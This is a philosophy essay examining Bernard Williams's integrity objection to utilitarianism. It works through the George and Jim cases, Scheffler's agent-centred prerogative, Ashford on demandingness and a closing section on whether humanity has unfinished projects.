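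George resembles the lexicographer in that what he should do depends on what somebody else is keen to do. But George has only just finished his doctorate, and Williams never says that opposing chemical weapons is central to his life. Jim is even less like the lexicographer. Williams did count a hatred of killing as a project, but Jim, a botanist, is unlikely to have built his life around it. The argument about the committed man therefore applies to George and Jim only if it also works for convictions that matter deeply to someone without being the centre of his life.

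### What the argument is meant to prove

Richard Hare, who had taught Williams at Oxford, took George and Jim to be counterexamples. On his reading, the argument is short:

1. Utilitarians must tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot.
2. Both of these acts would be wrong.
3. So utilitarianism is false.

Williams rejected this reading in 1995. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that any resonance readers find in the stories is "not the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition". His original essay supports this about Jim, since he thought the utilitarian was probably right in that case. Hare's reading is still understandable, because Williams did say that the utilitarian was wrong about George, and one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. But Williams reached that verdict only after the argument about projects, and did not ask readers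 to start from it.

Venkatesh thinks the objection is about psychology. Williams had asked how a man could come to regard a project round which he has built his life as one satisfaction among others, "and a dispensable one". Venkatesh finds two attitudes in this question, and builds the argument from them:

1. Nobody can be committed to a project while regarding it impartially or as dispensable.
2. Anyone who accepts utilitarianism regards all projects impartially and as dispensable.
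3. So nobody who accepts utilitarianism can have commitments.

People regard their projects impartially if they do not value them more just because the projects are their own. They regard a project as dispensable if, in their ordinary decision-making, they are willing to consider options in which they drop it or act seriously against it. A committed person can still give up a project in extreme circumstances. Venkatesh imagines Satan promising untold suffering unless you give up yours, and says that anyone who still refused would be dangerously fanatical. But the committed person has to decide in an unfamiliar and disturbing way, because something she normally takes for granted is now in question, whereas the utilitarian compares totals as usual.

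This reading fits the text well and applies to both cases. Jim's desperate thoughts of seizing a gun suggest he does not yet regard killing a prisoner as one of his options. If he went on to shoot one, that would not show he had never been committed to not killing. George could likewise take the job and still oppose chemical weapons.

However, the first premise is less secure than it looks. A teacher can mark her own daughter's exam exactly as she marks everyone else's and still be devoted to her. So people can regard those they love impartially for a particular purpose. Perhaps they cannot do so in every decision they make, and the premise is more plausible if we take it that way.

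The second premise has a possible exception, which Venkatesh takes from Harry Frankfurt. A utilitarian might be so certain that her project would never reduce well-being that she never thought of dropping it. Venkatesh replies that such certainty is rarely justified. The lexicographer, for example, could not have been sure that no vandal would ever threaten the library.

Venkatesh nevertheless sides with the utilitarian. He accepts the conclusion but denies that it is so bad, because he thinks people ought not to be committed to their projects in Williams's sense. Our projects depend on other people's, so someone who refuses to regard his own as dispensable for their sake may fail to engage properly with those people, or even with the project. The lexicographer, for instance, depends on the old people who tell him their words. If one of them needed looking after for a year and it never occurred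 to him to stop work, something would be wrong with his interest in the language.

This gives the lexicographer good reason to be able to consider stopping, but not to regard the dictionary *impartially*, because he owes the speakers something that he does not owe to 500 strangers who like quizzes. Venkatesh argues separately that impartiality need not detach people from themselves. He also seems drawn to the opposing view, since in his acknowledgements he thanks his partner for showing him the joys of a kind of commitment that he endorses wholeheartedly, "despite Chapter Four".

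Marshall reads the objection as one about authority, in particular the authority of a person's own ethical judgements. His version can be put like this:

1. A person's commitments give him reasons, which other considerations may outweigh but cannot disqualify.
2. Impartial moral theories tell him to decide as if he had only the reasons that anyone would have in his place.
3. So impartial moral theories tell him to ignore reasons that he really has.

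Marshall gives the example of a diner who likes both pork schnitzel and spaghetti carbonara. If she only wants a nice meal, she can swap one for the other and lose nothing. If she is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, she cannot treat her objection to both dishes as one more taste to weigh against her appetite. Marshall thinks utilitarianism is at best one commitment among several, so it has no authority over the rest.

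Commitments can also conflict with one another. Marshall finds much the same argument in a 1965 essay by Williams, which uses the example of Agamemnon, who has to sacrifice his daughter before a goddess will let his fleet sail to Troy. Agamemnon may decide that he must do it, but his obligation to his daughter remains. He will regret what he did to her even if he thinks he could have done nothing better.

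Jim's case is similar on this reading. He probably should shoot, but his horror of killing an innocent man gives him a real reason not to, and he would have to stop being himself to find the decision obvious.

Marshall's best evidence comes from Williams's 1976 essay. A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Many moral theories would allow him to save her. But Williams said that if the man thinks not only that she is his wife but also that morality permits a husband to rescue his wife first in such a case, he has had "one thought too many". These theories allow the man to do exactly what he wants, so the problem cannot be that they are too demanding.

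Marshall uses this case against Samuel Scheffler, who proposed an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have impartially. Even with this permission, the rescuer would be consulting a moral theory about whether he may put his wife first. The permission does not fit George's case very well either. Marshall takes it to depend on how burdensome the alternative would be, but George would gain a decent salary and a happier family by taking the job. He objects to the job out of conviction rather than because it would be a burden.

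Marshall's reading fits Williams's later work better than it fits the passage about the channel. He thinks the objection applies to any impartial moral theory, and Williams did say in 1976 that Kantians do better than utilitarians here but still not well enough. But a Kantian who believes that one must never kill an innocent person would tell Jim to refuse, whatever the captain had in mind and however many prisoners there were. Her advice might be terrible, but it would not turn Jim into a channel for other people's projects. A large part of Williams's complaint in 1973 was that utilitarianism does turn people into such channels.

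A bolder reading comes from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, whom Marshall also criticises. As he reports it, she takes Williams to be claiming that people have no reason to obey a morality that makes extreme demands on them all the time:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if he could reach that conclusion by sound reasoning from motives he already has.
2. A life of constant impartiality would prevent him from ever acting on his most basic motives.
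3. Sound reasoning cannot start from those motives and end by ruling out acting on them.
4. So he has no reason to live such a life.

The first premise is Williams's own internal reasons thesis, which he defended in later work. Chappell thinks the thesis is too unclear to support the argument. If the motives I "already have" are only those I am conscious of, even a sensible suggestion that has not occurred to me gives me no reason to act. If they include whatever belongs to human nature, they may include a motive to be moral. Marshall replies that Williams held neither interpretation. Williams said that people can be ignorant of their own motives, and thought that motives differ a good deal between people.

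Jim's case raises a simpler difficulty for Chappell's reading. If Jim probably ought to shoot, he has a reason to shoot, presumably because he cares whether nineteen people live. Marshall also points out that the utilitarian is asking Jim to fire a single shot and George to take a job that would be good for his children, not asking either man for a lifetime of impartiality. It is hard to see how these requests could cut either man off from *all* his basic motives.

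None of this explains why George should refuse. Venkatesh's argument, if sound, shows that George cannot be both a utilitarian and a committed opponent of chemical weapons, but not which he should be. Marshall's shows that George's conviction gives him a real reason to refuse, but that reason may still be outweighed. Williams's verdict therefore seems to rest on the further judgement that George's conviction outweighs his family's troubles and the rival's zeal. A utilitarian could accept everything Venkatesh and Marshall attribute to Williams and still reject this judgement.

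### Does utilitarianism both need and forbid commitments?

Williams said that utilitarianism "cannot coherently describe the relations between a man's projects and his actions". This suggests a more serious charge, that the theory contradicts itself. Venkatesh constructs the charge by adding two premises to his earlier argument, which concluded that nobody who accepts utilitarianism can have commitments:

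4. Utilitarianism requires people to accept utilitarianism.
5. Utilitarianism requires people to have commitments.

If both premises are true, the theory requires people to do two things they cannot do together. Marshall similarly objects that utilitarians have to encourage the projects that matter most to people's happiness and then tell the same people to deliberate as though they had never had those projects.

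One might try to support the fifth premise with Williams's point that utilitarianism would be vacuous if people had no projects of their own. Venkatesh has two good replies. First, a theory can presuppose something without telling people to bring it about. Doctors would have nothing to do if nobody were ever ill, but they don't advise people to fall ill. Second, utilitarianism requires people to have preferences, but these need not be commitments. Venkatesh borrows Derek Parfit's example of a world whose inhabitants have only the drabbest things in their lives. Suppose they prefer muzak to silence and potatoes to gruel, and care about nothing else. A utilitarian would still know what to do for them, even though they have no commitments.

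The claim that commitments make people happier is better support. Venkatesh grants that some kinds of commitment would probably make most of us happier, but adds that commitments also feature in some of the worst lives, because marriages break up and martyrs die for lost causes. Marshall thinks Williams offered hardly any argument for the claim. Even if it is true, utilitarianism tells me to maximize total happiness, not just my own. If I gave up my commitments, I might be less happy but do so much more for other people that total happiness rose.

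An obvious response is that a world in which everyone gave up their commitments would be miserable. Venkatesh answers it with a case from Fred Feldman. Several adults have taken some children ice skating and are spread out around the edge of the pond. The ice breaks under a child in the middle, equally far from all of them, and there is no time to talk. The ice is so thin that if two or more adults go out to the child, everyone will fall in. You are one of the adults, and you know that nobody else will move. You should clearly go, even though it would be a disaster if everyone did. In the same way, it could be best for me to give up my commitments, given that other people will keep theirs.

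Suppose each of a hundred people has a well-being of 10 with commitments and 4 without. People without commitments have more time to help others with theirs. Each helper does 9 units of good if everyone else has commitments, and proportionately less as more people give theirs up, because fewer commitments remain to help with.

| People who give up their commitments | Total well-being |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
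| 1 | 1,003 |
| 17 | 1,026 |
| 50 | 927 |
| 100 | 400 |

The first person to give up her commitments loses 6 units and does 9 units of good, so a utilitarian should tell her to do it. This shows that utilitarianism does not require *everyone* to have commitments. But the total is highest when seventeen people have given theirs up, so the other eighty-three ought to keep theirs. If those eighty-three must also accept utilitarianism, they face the same contradiction. Similarly, in the skating case, once one adult has set off across the ice, all the others have to stay where they are.

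Venkatesh could reply that hardly anyone has given up their commitments for the general good, so nearly everybody who considers the question is like the first adult. That may be so, but it would be strange if utilitarianism were coherent only while few people followed it. He would do better to question the fourth premise and say that utilitarianism does not require the eighty-three to accept it. But he is reluctant, because he thinks utilitarians should defend their way of thinking rather than keep people from adopting it.

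Williams had already noticed that utilitarians have no reason to want everyone to think alike. He imagined an enlightened utilitarian community whose citizens begin to make reckless decisions and grumble about arrangements that science has shown to be for the best. The government sets up a reservation for people with thoroughly non-utilitarian beliefs, such as magical ones, and secretly televises the worst results to everybody else. If the plan works, much of what the people on the reservation do is right by utilitarian standards, even though they could not do it if they accepted utilitarianism.

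Many utilitarians deny the fourth premise, because they regard utilitarianism as a standard of rightness and not as a way of deliberating. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, gave the best-known version of this reply. *The Alienation Objection* describes his "sophisticated" consequentialist as committed to leading a life that is in fact best by consequentialist standards, but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist. The lexicographer could then work on his dictionary for love of the language and seldom calculate the consequences. Williams had doubted in 1973 that utilitarians could separate the standard from deliberation so easily. He thought that utilitarians ask which act is right in order to decide what to do, so a standard that nobody should use in deciding would have very little point. If they reply that people should have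 whatever habits of thought are for the best, utilitarian or not, then Williams thinks utilitarianism's fate is "to usher itself from the scene". This conclusion is a little hasty, since legislators and parents could still use the standard when nobody else did. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, raise a difficulty that may be harder to avoid. Railton had suggested that a consequentialist's principles could govern a friendship without being the motive for it. Cocking and Oakley argue that the problem goes beyond motives, because the conditions under which someone would end a relationship partly determine what kind of relationship it is. The same seems true of the dictionary. If the lexicographer is disposed to drop it as soon as it stops being for the best, he is treating it as dispensable, even if that never happens and he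 never thinks about it.

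## The affluent giver, the devoted utilitarian and the committed racist

Critics can challenge Williams with harder cases than that of the lexicographer, who easily wins our sympathy when a utilitarian tells him to abandon his dictionary for pub quizzes. An affluent woman could save strangers' lives by giving up something she loves. A devoted utilitarian has built his life around the general good, so it is unclear what utilitarianism could alienate him from. Williams's argument also seems to protect a committed racist, whose life is built around something vile.

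### The affluent giver

Suppose a dentist plays the viola in an amateur quartet that she founded twenty years ago. It takes up most of her evenings and a good deal of money. If she saw patients on those evenings instead, and gave away what she earned along with the money she now spends on the quartet, she would save several strangers' lives each year. A utilitarian would tell her to stop playing, because her devotion to the quartet counts but will hardly outweigh several lives.

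*Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* (2018) distinguishes the breadth of such demands from their depth. They are broad because they apply at every moment and reach into every part of life, and deep because most of us could meet them only through large sacrifices. George and Jim each face a single decision, but the dentist faces hers every evening, and the quartet will soon cease to exist if she keeps following the utilitarian's advice.

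Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, used our obligations to people in need to turn the integrity objection around. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any plausible morality sometimes requires people to set their commitments aside in an emergency.
2. Because the world contains such extremes of wealth and poverty, affluent people can nearly always save somebody from an emergency.
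3. So any plausible morality, including Williams's own, now makes extreme demands on affluent people.
4. Integrity worth having must fit a person's real obligations.
5. So affluent people cannot appeal to their integrity to escape these demands.

Williams's view of Jim suggests that he would have accepted the first premise. The fourth is more controversial, but the dentist's case shows why it is attractive. Suppose she thinks of herself as someone who would never leave a child to die, and maintains this belief by throwing away letters from charities unopened. Her playing comes from something she cares about, but it has only a poor sort of unity with the rest of her life because it also depends on her avoiding thinking about something else she cares about.

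Ashford concludes that no theory can easily explain how to avoid a conflict between our obligations and our projects, and she counts it as a strength of utilitarianism that it reflects this. She also thinks we could achieve a state of the world in which utilitarian obligations would not seriously interfere with people's projects. Suppose a hundred rich people could end an emergency by giving up 5 units of well-being each. If only ten are willing, each has to give up 50, so the dentist may have to sell her viola because the other ninety are unwilling to give up anything.

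This brings her closer to Jim, since her duties grow when other people are unwilling to do theirs. Philip Pettit has argued that someone who has done her fair share can justify herself to others, and that the people who did nothing are to blame if a child then dies. He seems right about blame, but his argument does not show that she may stop at 5 units, because the child still needs help and she can still give it.

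*Consequentialism, integrity and demandingness* replies to Ashford that we have general obligations to humanity, but should not model them on the duty to rescue a particular person in front of us. If the dentist passes a pond on her way to rehearsal and sees a child drowning, she should obviously wade in. If another child is drowning there every evening after that, she should probably spend some time building a fence, but it is less obvious that she must spend every evening at the pond for the rest of her life. Yet the hundredth child has as strong a claim to help as the first, and Ashford's point is that moral theories cannot easily explain what has changed if she may eventually go to rehearsal.

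Replacing utilitarianism with another theory may not make morality much less demanding. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, examined T. M. Scanlon's view that acts are wrong if they break principles nobody could reasonably reject. She argued that its duties to people in need are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones at present, and that the view would remain exceedingly demanding even in a much better world. Hills (2010), in *Utilitarianism, contractualism and demandingness*, answered that utilitarianism is more demanding than people usually notice, because it implies extremely stringent duties to wild animals. If she is right, Ashford was too hopeful about utilitarianism, because the dentist would still have to spend her evenings helping hungry wild animals once nobody was starving.

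Suppose Ashford's better world arrives and the foxes are well too. The dentist can then keep her quartet, because nobody needs the resources it takes up. As a utilitarian, she must still be ready to give it up as soon as somebody needs them. Venkatesh sympathises with Ashford but thinks, for this kind of reason, that Ashford has not fully answered Williams.

### Giving one's own losses extra weight

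An obvious compromise is to give the dentist's own projects some extra weight, though not unlimited weight. Scheffler (1982) developed such a theory in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. He thought that if Williams were objecting only that people may have to give up their projects, the objection would count against almost every theory except egoism, so he restated it. In his version, consequentialism requires people to devote energy to their projects in strict proportion to the impersonal value of doing so, but people's concern for their projects, like the dentist's love of the quartet, does not develop in proportion to that value.

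This version is also broader than Williams's. For Scheffler, it doesn't matter whether the strangers need help because of other people's projects or an earthquake. In either case, how the dentist spends the evenings depends on the state of the world.

One might try to meet the objection by counting integrity among the goods to promote. Scheffler thought this would fail, because people would still have to weigh their own concerns strictly by their contribution to the total. George would have to betray his own convictions if that would stop two other chemists from betraying theirs. Letting people do as they like half the time and making them serve the general good the other half would not help either. It would permit murder during the egoist half, and people who alternated between perfect egoism and perfect consequentialism would hardly have unified lives.

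Scheffler proposed an agent-centred prerogative instead, which lets each person give her own interests some number of times more weight than other people's. As he later restated it, she may decline to do what would be best overall unless her declining would leave others worse off by more than that many times what she would lose by doing it. Suppose the number is five and she would lose 10 units by helping. Her loss then counts as 50, so she may refuse if others would gain 40 from her help, but not if they would gain 60. She may help in both cases, since the prerogative never forbids anyone to bring about the best outcome.

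This could make a large difference to the dentist. Suppose that each gift brings somebody 60 units, and that she loses 1 unit by making the first, 2 by making the second, 3 by making the third and so on, as she gives up more of what she cares about. A utilitarian would have her make fifty-nine gifts and lose 1,770 units in total. With the fivefold weighting she must make only eleven, and loses 66. She is then free to stop, because the 12 units she would lose by making the twelfth count as 60.

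Scheffler explained why there should be a prerogative, but not how large the number should be or whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. People have their own points of view and care more about their projects than an impartial observer would. One way to respect this is to let them act on it. A consequentialist can reply that she respects it more, because she wants as many people as possible to succeed in their projects. Scheffler thought both responses reasonable and did not claim to have refuted the second. The dentist's case favours the consequentialist more than the lexicographer's did, since the strangers have projects too and will lose all of them if they die.

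### The prerogative in George's and Jim's cases

With the invented numbers for George, the rival would do 4 units more harm than George, whose family would lose 2 units without the salary. If he refuses, other people lose 6 units in total. Accepting would cause him 1 unit of distress, which counts as 5. Under the prerogative, he must therefore take the job.

George could refuse if we counted his losses six times instead of five, or if we counted having to act against his convictions as a further loss. If that further loss were 2, his total sacrifice would be 3, which would count as 15. But if the rival would do 20 units of harm, refusing would leave others 16 worse off, and George would still have to accept. He has even less basis for refusing if we count his family's gain as his own, which is natural since he loves them. He then gains by taking the job, as Marshall complained, and has no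 sacrifice to multiply.

Jim has even less freedom to refuse. Suppose killing a man would ruin Jim's life as completely as dying would. The fivefold weighting would count this as the loss of five lives, but nineteen more people will die if he refuses, so he must shoot. Scheffler's view also gives him no special protection if the captain asks him to shoot a villager who is in no danger, because the numbers are nearly the same. People who think that Jim may shoot a prisoner but not the villager need another principle.

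Even when the prerogative helps George, it only *permits* him to refuse. He may also accept, because accepting has the best results. Williams thought the utilitarian solution was wrong in George's case, but a permission to refuse does not make accepting wrong. Scheffler saw no reason to go further, since someone who willingly brings about the best outcome is not alienated from his actions. George W. Harris (1989) disagreed in *Integrity and agent centered restrictions*, arguing that a theory can account for integrity only if it includes agent-centred restrictions, which forbid some acts even when they would have the best results.

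A general restriction on weapons research would give Williams's answer, but it would apply equally to a chemist who had never formed an opinion about chemical weapons. For Williams, it matters that the conviction is George's own, and neither a general restriction nor a general permission refers to George's convictions.

### Killing one's uncle

Shelly Kagan objected in 1984 that Scheffler's prerogative permits too much. Most people think that I need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose the money is worth 10 units to me and the life is worth 1,000 to the stranger. Then I may keep my money only if my losses count at least a hundred times as much as the stranger's. But suppose I could inherit $10,000 by killing my rich uncle, whose life is also worth 1,000 units to him. If I leave him alone, I miss out on 10 units, which count as 1,000, so I may kill him. If we lower the weighting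 to protect my uncle, I have to pay to save the stranger.

George's laboratory raises the same difficulty. Suppose a chemist with no family and no scruples would gain 2 units from the salary, his research would do 6 units of harm, and nobody else wants the job. Even at the fivefold weighting, his loss from turning the job down counts as 10, which is more than the harm, so he is permitted to develop weapons that would otherwise not exist.

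Scheffler answered Kagan in a 1992 essay, which he added to the revised edition of his book. He first replied that the two sums of $10,000 are not worth the same to me, because losing money I have is usually worse than missing out on more. And a murderer who inherits also faces horror, disgrace and the risk of prison, so most people would be better off without the money.

This is true of most people, but it seems to leave a psychopath who feels no horror and will not get caught free to murder. Scheffler doubted that killing would really be good even for him. He also noted that a world in which people routinely killed for profit would be catastrophic, whereas a world in which they seldom spend large sums on strangers is merely far from ideal. But one secret murder does not produce the catastrophic world, and the prerogative applies to one act at a time. Scheffler suggested that it might apply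 to general rules instead, but he admitted that this would be controversial.

His other reply was to change the prerogative so that I may favour my own interests only if I do not harm anyone in doing so. He had defended this version in his doctoral thesis but gave it up because he thought any reason for it would also be a reason to forbid harming people even when this led to the best outcome. He did not think anyone had explained such a ban satisfactorily. By 1992 he had changed his mind. Prohibitions on harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm. That is a reason to draw the line at harming when we decide which less-than-best acts to permit, but it does not show that harming is wrong when it leads to the best outcome.

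Under the revised prerogative, I may not kill my uncle because I want his money for myself, and the unscrupulous chemist may not work in the laboratory. But suppose I would give the inheritance away, it would save two strangers, and nothing else would do as much good. Killing my uncle would then have the best results, and Scheffler's theory would permit it. He accepted that theories like his conflict with some of our moral convictions. He thought they were mainly useful for challenging consequentialists to explain why they reject the prerogative, and everyone else to explain why they believe in the restrictions.

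### The devoted utilitarian

Someone whose life's project is already to bring about the best outcome doesn't need a prerogative. Suppose a man became a utilitarian at nineteen and has arranged his life around it. He works for a charity that distributes mosquito nets and lives on half his salary. If he learned that he could do more good by treating parasitic worms, he would change jobs without regret.

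Williams contrasted the committed man's own decision with what the utilitarian calculation requires. Venkatesh points out that these need not conflict, because a person can adopt utilitarianism as a project, as Williams's own remarks about higher-order projects imply. When the charity worker follows the calculation, he does what he most deeply wants. In George's place he could take the job, work as slowly as possible and feel no inner conflict.

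Sarah Conly's "Utilitarianism and Integrity" (1983) is a well-known defence of the utilitarian. One way to develop such a defence is to ask what is so bad about being a channel for other people's projects. A doctor in an emergency department cannot say what she will be doing in an hour, because it depends on who falls off a ladder or starts a fight. Nobody thinks this makes her work any less her own, because her work is to respond to whatever comes through the door. The charity worker could likewise say that her work is to respond to whatever happens anywhere in the world.

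Williams might reply that the general project is empty unless somebody has other projects, but this only means that not everybody could be like the charity worker. His project is not empty, because other people want to raise children and play the viola, and he wants to help them do it.

A better question is whether the charity worker is committed to anything. On Venkatesh's account, committed people do not regard their projects as dispensable, but the charity worker has to regard even his utilitarianism that way. If a pill would turn him into a warm-hearted nurse who never calculated anything and did slightly more good, he ought to swallow it. His willingness to do so may in fact show commitment, because he is devoted to people's well-being and not to a career in promoting it. Similarly, a mother who gives up custody of her son because he will be safer elsewhere can still be devoted to him.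 If the charity worker swallows the pill for other people's sake, he seems to have as much integrity as anyone could ask for.

Williams's objection does not apply to the devoted utilitarian, or at least not in the form that applies to the lexicographer. But he is unusual in having nothing else to be alienated from. If he had a daughter who was ill in hospital on the night of an important fundraising dinner, he would want both to stay with her and to raise the money, and both wishes would be his own. If utilitarianism were just one of his commitments, he might sometimes put it second. As a utilitarian, though, he must always let the calculation decide, including how much his being her father should count. Adopting utilitarianism as a project leaves his other attachments in place but requires him to subordinate them all to it.

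Utilitarians could use the charity worker as a general answer to Williams only by recommending that the rest of us become more like him, which some of them might be happy to do. But George opposes chemical weapons themselves, not merely the harm they do, and it would not help him to learn that a man with different convictions could have taken the job cheerfully.

### The committed racist

Suppose a landlord has believed all his life that people from a certain minority should live apart from everyone else. He has lost friends over it and has turned down good offers for his houses. A family from the minority now needs his empty flat. They would gain 20 units of well-being by living there, and he would suffer 5 units of distress, so a utilitarian would tell him to rent it to them.

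The landlord's refusals come from convictions with which he deeply identifies, so he has integrity in Williams's sense. If he lets the flat because the utilitarian's calculation favours it, he acts against those convictions, as George would if he took the job. The landlord is also authentic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Williams was deeply impressed by the importance of *subjective* integrity or authenticity.

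Scheffler noticed the problem, giving as examples a charming con artist, a sadist who makes a living by torturing political prisoners, and a mercenary who loves violence. He could not decide whether such people lack integrity or whether integrity is not enough, and thought that ordinary language gives some support to each view. Either way, he did not think morality had to accommodate their projects.

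His arithmetic favours the landlord more than this suggests. The landlord's 5 units of distress count as 25, which is more than the family would gain, so he is permitted to leave the flat empty. Forbidding harm may not change the result, because the landlord can say that he is only failing to help. Scheffler did allow that a full version of the prerogative would also forbid other abhorrent acts, such as lying and theft, and he could add discrimination. But he would then be excluding the landlord's project because it is bad, regardless of the numbers.

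A critic might conclude that integrity has no moral weight, because the landlord has as much integrity as George and it gives him no reason to turn the family away. On this view, any reason George has to refuse the job must be that chemical weapons are terrible, not that he is true to himself.

This argument is too quick, because integrity could have weight only when the project is decent enough. Similarly, a promise to murder somebody gives me no reason to do it, but nobody infers that promises never give us reasons. We can test this by comparing George and the landlord with people in their positions who have no convictions on the subject. Many people will think that George has a reason to refuse the laboratory that an indifferent chemist lacks, but hardly anyone will think that the landlord has a reason to refuse the family that an indifferent landlord lacks. This difference fits the view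 that integrity has conditional weight much better than the view that it has none.

The conditional view raises a problem for Williams, however, because it needs a standard for which projects are decent enough, and a utilitarian can offer one. Ashford's requirement that integrity fit a person's real obligations raises the same problem. It deals with the landlord easily, but if utilitarians are right about what our real obligations are, it also implies that integrity worth having would lead George to take the laboratory job. So one cannot use the conditional view to show that utilitarians are wrong about George without already having some other reason to think so.

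Perhaps Williams never meant integrity to justify anything. In Smart and Williams he said that his considerations do not by themselves solve practical dilemmas, though he hoped they would suggest other ways of thinking about such dilemmas. He also denied that integrity is a motive, so neither George nor the landlord should be refusing *for the sake of* his integrity. On this reading, he was describing how actions come from people, good or bad, and objecting that utilitarianism misdescribes this.

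The landlord is awkward for the utilitarian too. Williams remarked that a strict utilitarian will discourage harmful projects but will still count the satisfactions of the "destructive agent" as a benefit. Unless she excludes such satisfactions, as Harsanyi did, she has to tell the landlord that his prejudice counted for 5 units and was outweighed by 20. This is a strange thing to say to a racist, because it treats his belief as a preference that happened to be too weak, and suggests that he would have been right if he had hated the family five times as much. We want him to let the flat because he is wrong about the family, and ideally because he has come to see that he is wrong.

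Reading Williams this way protects his argument against utilitarianism from the example of the racist, but it does not explain his verdict on George. If integrity justifies nothing, George's loyalty to his convictions cannot make his refusal right. To support that verdict, Williams seems to need both the conditional view and a non-utilitarian account of why opposition to chemical weapons deserves more respect than opposition to one's neighbours.

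### Impartial moralities other than utilitarianism

Kantians are well placed to offer such an account, because they already think that morality limits which projects people may pursue. But Williams had criticised Kantians too, using the case of a man who wonders whether he may rescue his own wife.

Barbara Herman defended Kantian ethics against Williams in "Integrity and Impartiality" (1983). She argued that a sense of duty can limit what a person is prepared to do without being what moves him to act. The husband can dive in simply because he loves his wife, without first consulting a moral principle. His sense of duty shows only in what he would not do for her, such as throwing another passenger out of the lifeboat to make room. Most wives would presumably not want a husband who would do anything to save them.

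Williams could still object that the limit may someday require a man to give up what makes his life worth living. A Kantian can accept this but deny that it makes the man's attachments shallow. The lexicographer would probably not steal another scholar's notes to finish his dictionary, but that does not show that he cares less about it than someone who would.

With a fixed limit, people also don't have to keep track of what everyone else wants. The lexicographer doesn't acquire a duty to abandon the dictionary when other people develop a taste for quizzes, and the landlord may not turn the family away because of their race, however many of his neighbours want him to.

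The dentist's case is harder for Kantians. They think our duty to help others leaves us some choice about whom to help and how much, so she could give generously and keep her quartet. But this freedom seems to shrink when she could easily save somebody's life, and if Ashford is right about the world, she is in that position every evening. A Kantian can promise her that she will never have to give up the viola merely because doing so would produce more good overall, but she may still have to give it up because there is always someone else whose life she could easily save.

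## Humanity's unfinished projects

Williams wrote about individuals such as George and Jim. His objection can protect a whole species, for instance from a proposal to replace humanity with AI, only if humanity has a project like the lexicographer's dictionary. A few philosophers have written as though it does, but they were trying to explain why human extinction would be bad, which is a slightly different task from extending Williams's argument.

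### Bennett's adventure

In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) started from a view that seems to leave little reason to care whether humanity continues. He thought that if it is wrong to create a miserable child, this is because an actual person will then be miserable. If nobody creates a happy child, no actual person goes without the happiness.

McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, sets out the rule that Bennett used to defend this. Whether we are obliged to do something depends only on the well-being of the people who would exist if we did *not* do it. If a couple decide against conceiving a happy child, that child will never exist, so his happiness cannot oblige them to conceive him. If they conceive a miserable child, he will exist, so his misery can oblige them not to conceive him. McMahan objected that Bennett's argument for the rule proves too much. If it is confused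 to regret the absence of happiness for someone who never existed, it should be equally confused to welcome the absence of misery for such a person.

Under Bennett's rule, the happiness of billions of possible people does not oblige us to keep humanity going, but he still wanted it to continue. Knutzen (2023) recounts in *Unfinished Business* that Bennett saw human history as a great "biological and spiritual adventure" with some long-term endeavours still incomplete, and thought it would be a shame if it stopped soon. He even raised the possibility of a duty to finish important business, but he ultimately called his stand unprincipled and treated it as a personal preference.

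A personal preference can be a project in Williams's wide sense, and if Bennett had given his life to this one, it would have been a commitment. But the commitment would have been Bennett's, with humanity as its object. Similarly, a supporter can be devoted to a football club that is not itself devoted to anything.

### Finishing what people have started

Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's preference into a reason others ought to recognise. The usual explanation of why extinction would be bad is that it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. This assumes that adding happy people makes the world better, which many philosophers deny. Knutzen finds the assumption fairly plausible but thinks extinction would also be bad for a reason that does not depend on it.

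Knutzen's explanation is about culture. Our ancestors took roughly a million years to get from one kind of stone tool to the next, but farming is only about 12,000 years old, and quantum mechanics about 100. Each generation now learns from earlier ones and adds something, and Knutzen sees no sign that people have nearly exhausted what they can do this way. If humanity died out soon, it would miss further good developments. He distances himself from older theories of progress, which tended to treat it as guaranteed and Europe as its leader, and says the evidence supports only cautious optimism.

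A valuable activity can be unfinished in Knutzen's sense only if it has a goal towards which people can make progress. Science has one, the systematic comprehension of nature, but art does not seem to. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It makes sense to ask whether people should go on making art, but little sense to ask whether they should finish it. Knutzen calls the value of carrying on "perpetuation-value" and the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal "progress-value". The goal must be worthwhile on independent grounds, since being halfway up a mountain does not by itself give a climber a reason to reach the top.

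Knutzen also thinks that moral goals cannot explain why humanity should continue. If there are going to be people, they should live under just institutions, but this is no reason for there to be people. Making sure that nobody goes hungry may matter more than launching another space probe, but he thinks that finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason for humanity to continue, and that feeding people is not. George's cause illustrates the point, since human extinction would completely achieve his goal of a world without chemical weapons.

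Knutzen thinks it would be meaningful for future people to find a unified theory of all physical forces, even if scientific discoveries made them no better off. He also compares futures in which people are equally well off on average. To illustrate with figures that are not his, suppose humanity could last either two million years with hardly any cultural development or one million years in which it came to understand nature fully, with the same number of people alive at any time. The first future contains twice as much well-being, but Knutzen thinks the second is more meaningful and that this is at least some reason to choose it.

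Knutzen thinks scientific progress can be worthwhile even if it makes nobody better off, because understanding nature is worth having and because people can identify with the search and find meaning in taking part. He contrasts science with people forming a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, although no one will ever see it from there and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. He accepts that the chain would be pointless.

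In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that humanity's history can be meaningful, and asks what follows if it is meaningful in the same way as one person's life. He uses Susan Wolf's account, on which people find meaning by actively engaging in projects that they care about and that are objectively worthwhile. Artists and reformers do this as much as scientists. Such projects also need never end. People have outlawed slavery in most countries, for example, but must keep working to uphold the ban. Someone drifting through life has a reason to find something worthwhile to do, so Masny thinks that even if humanity had never started a worthwhile project, it could have a reason to survive in order to start one. Knutzen accepts that in this case extinction would leave nothing unfinished, though it might be bad for other reasons.

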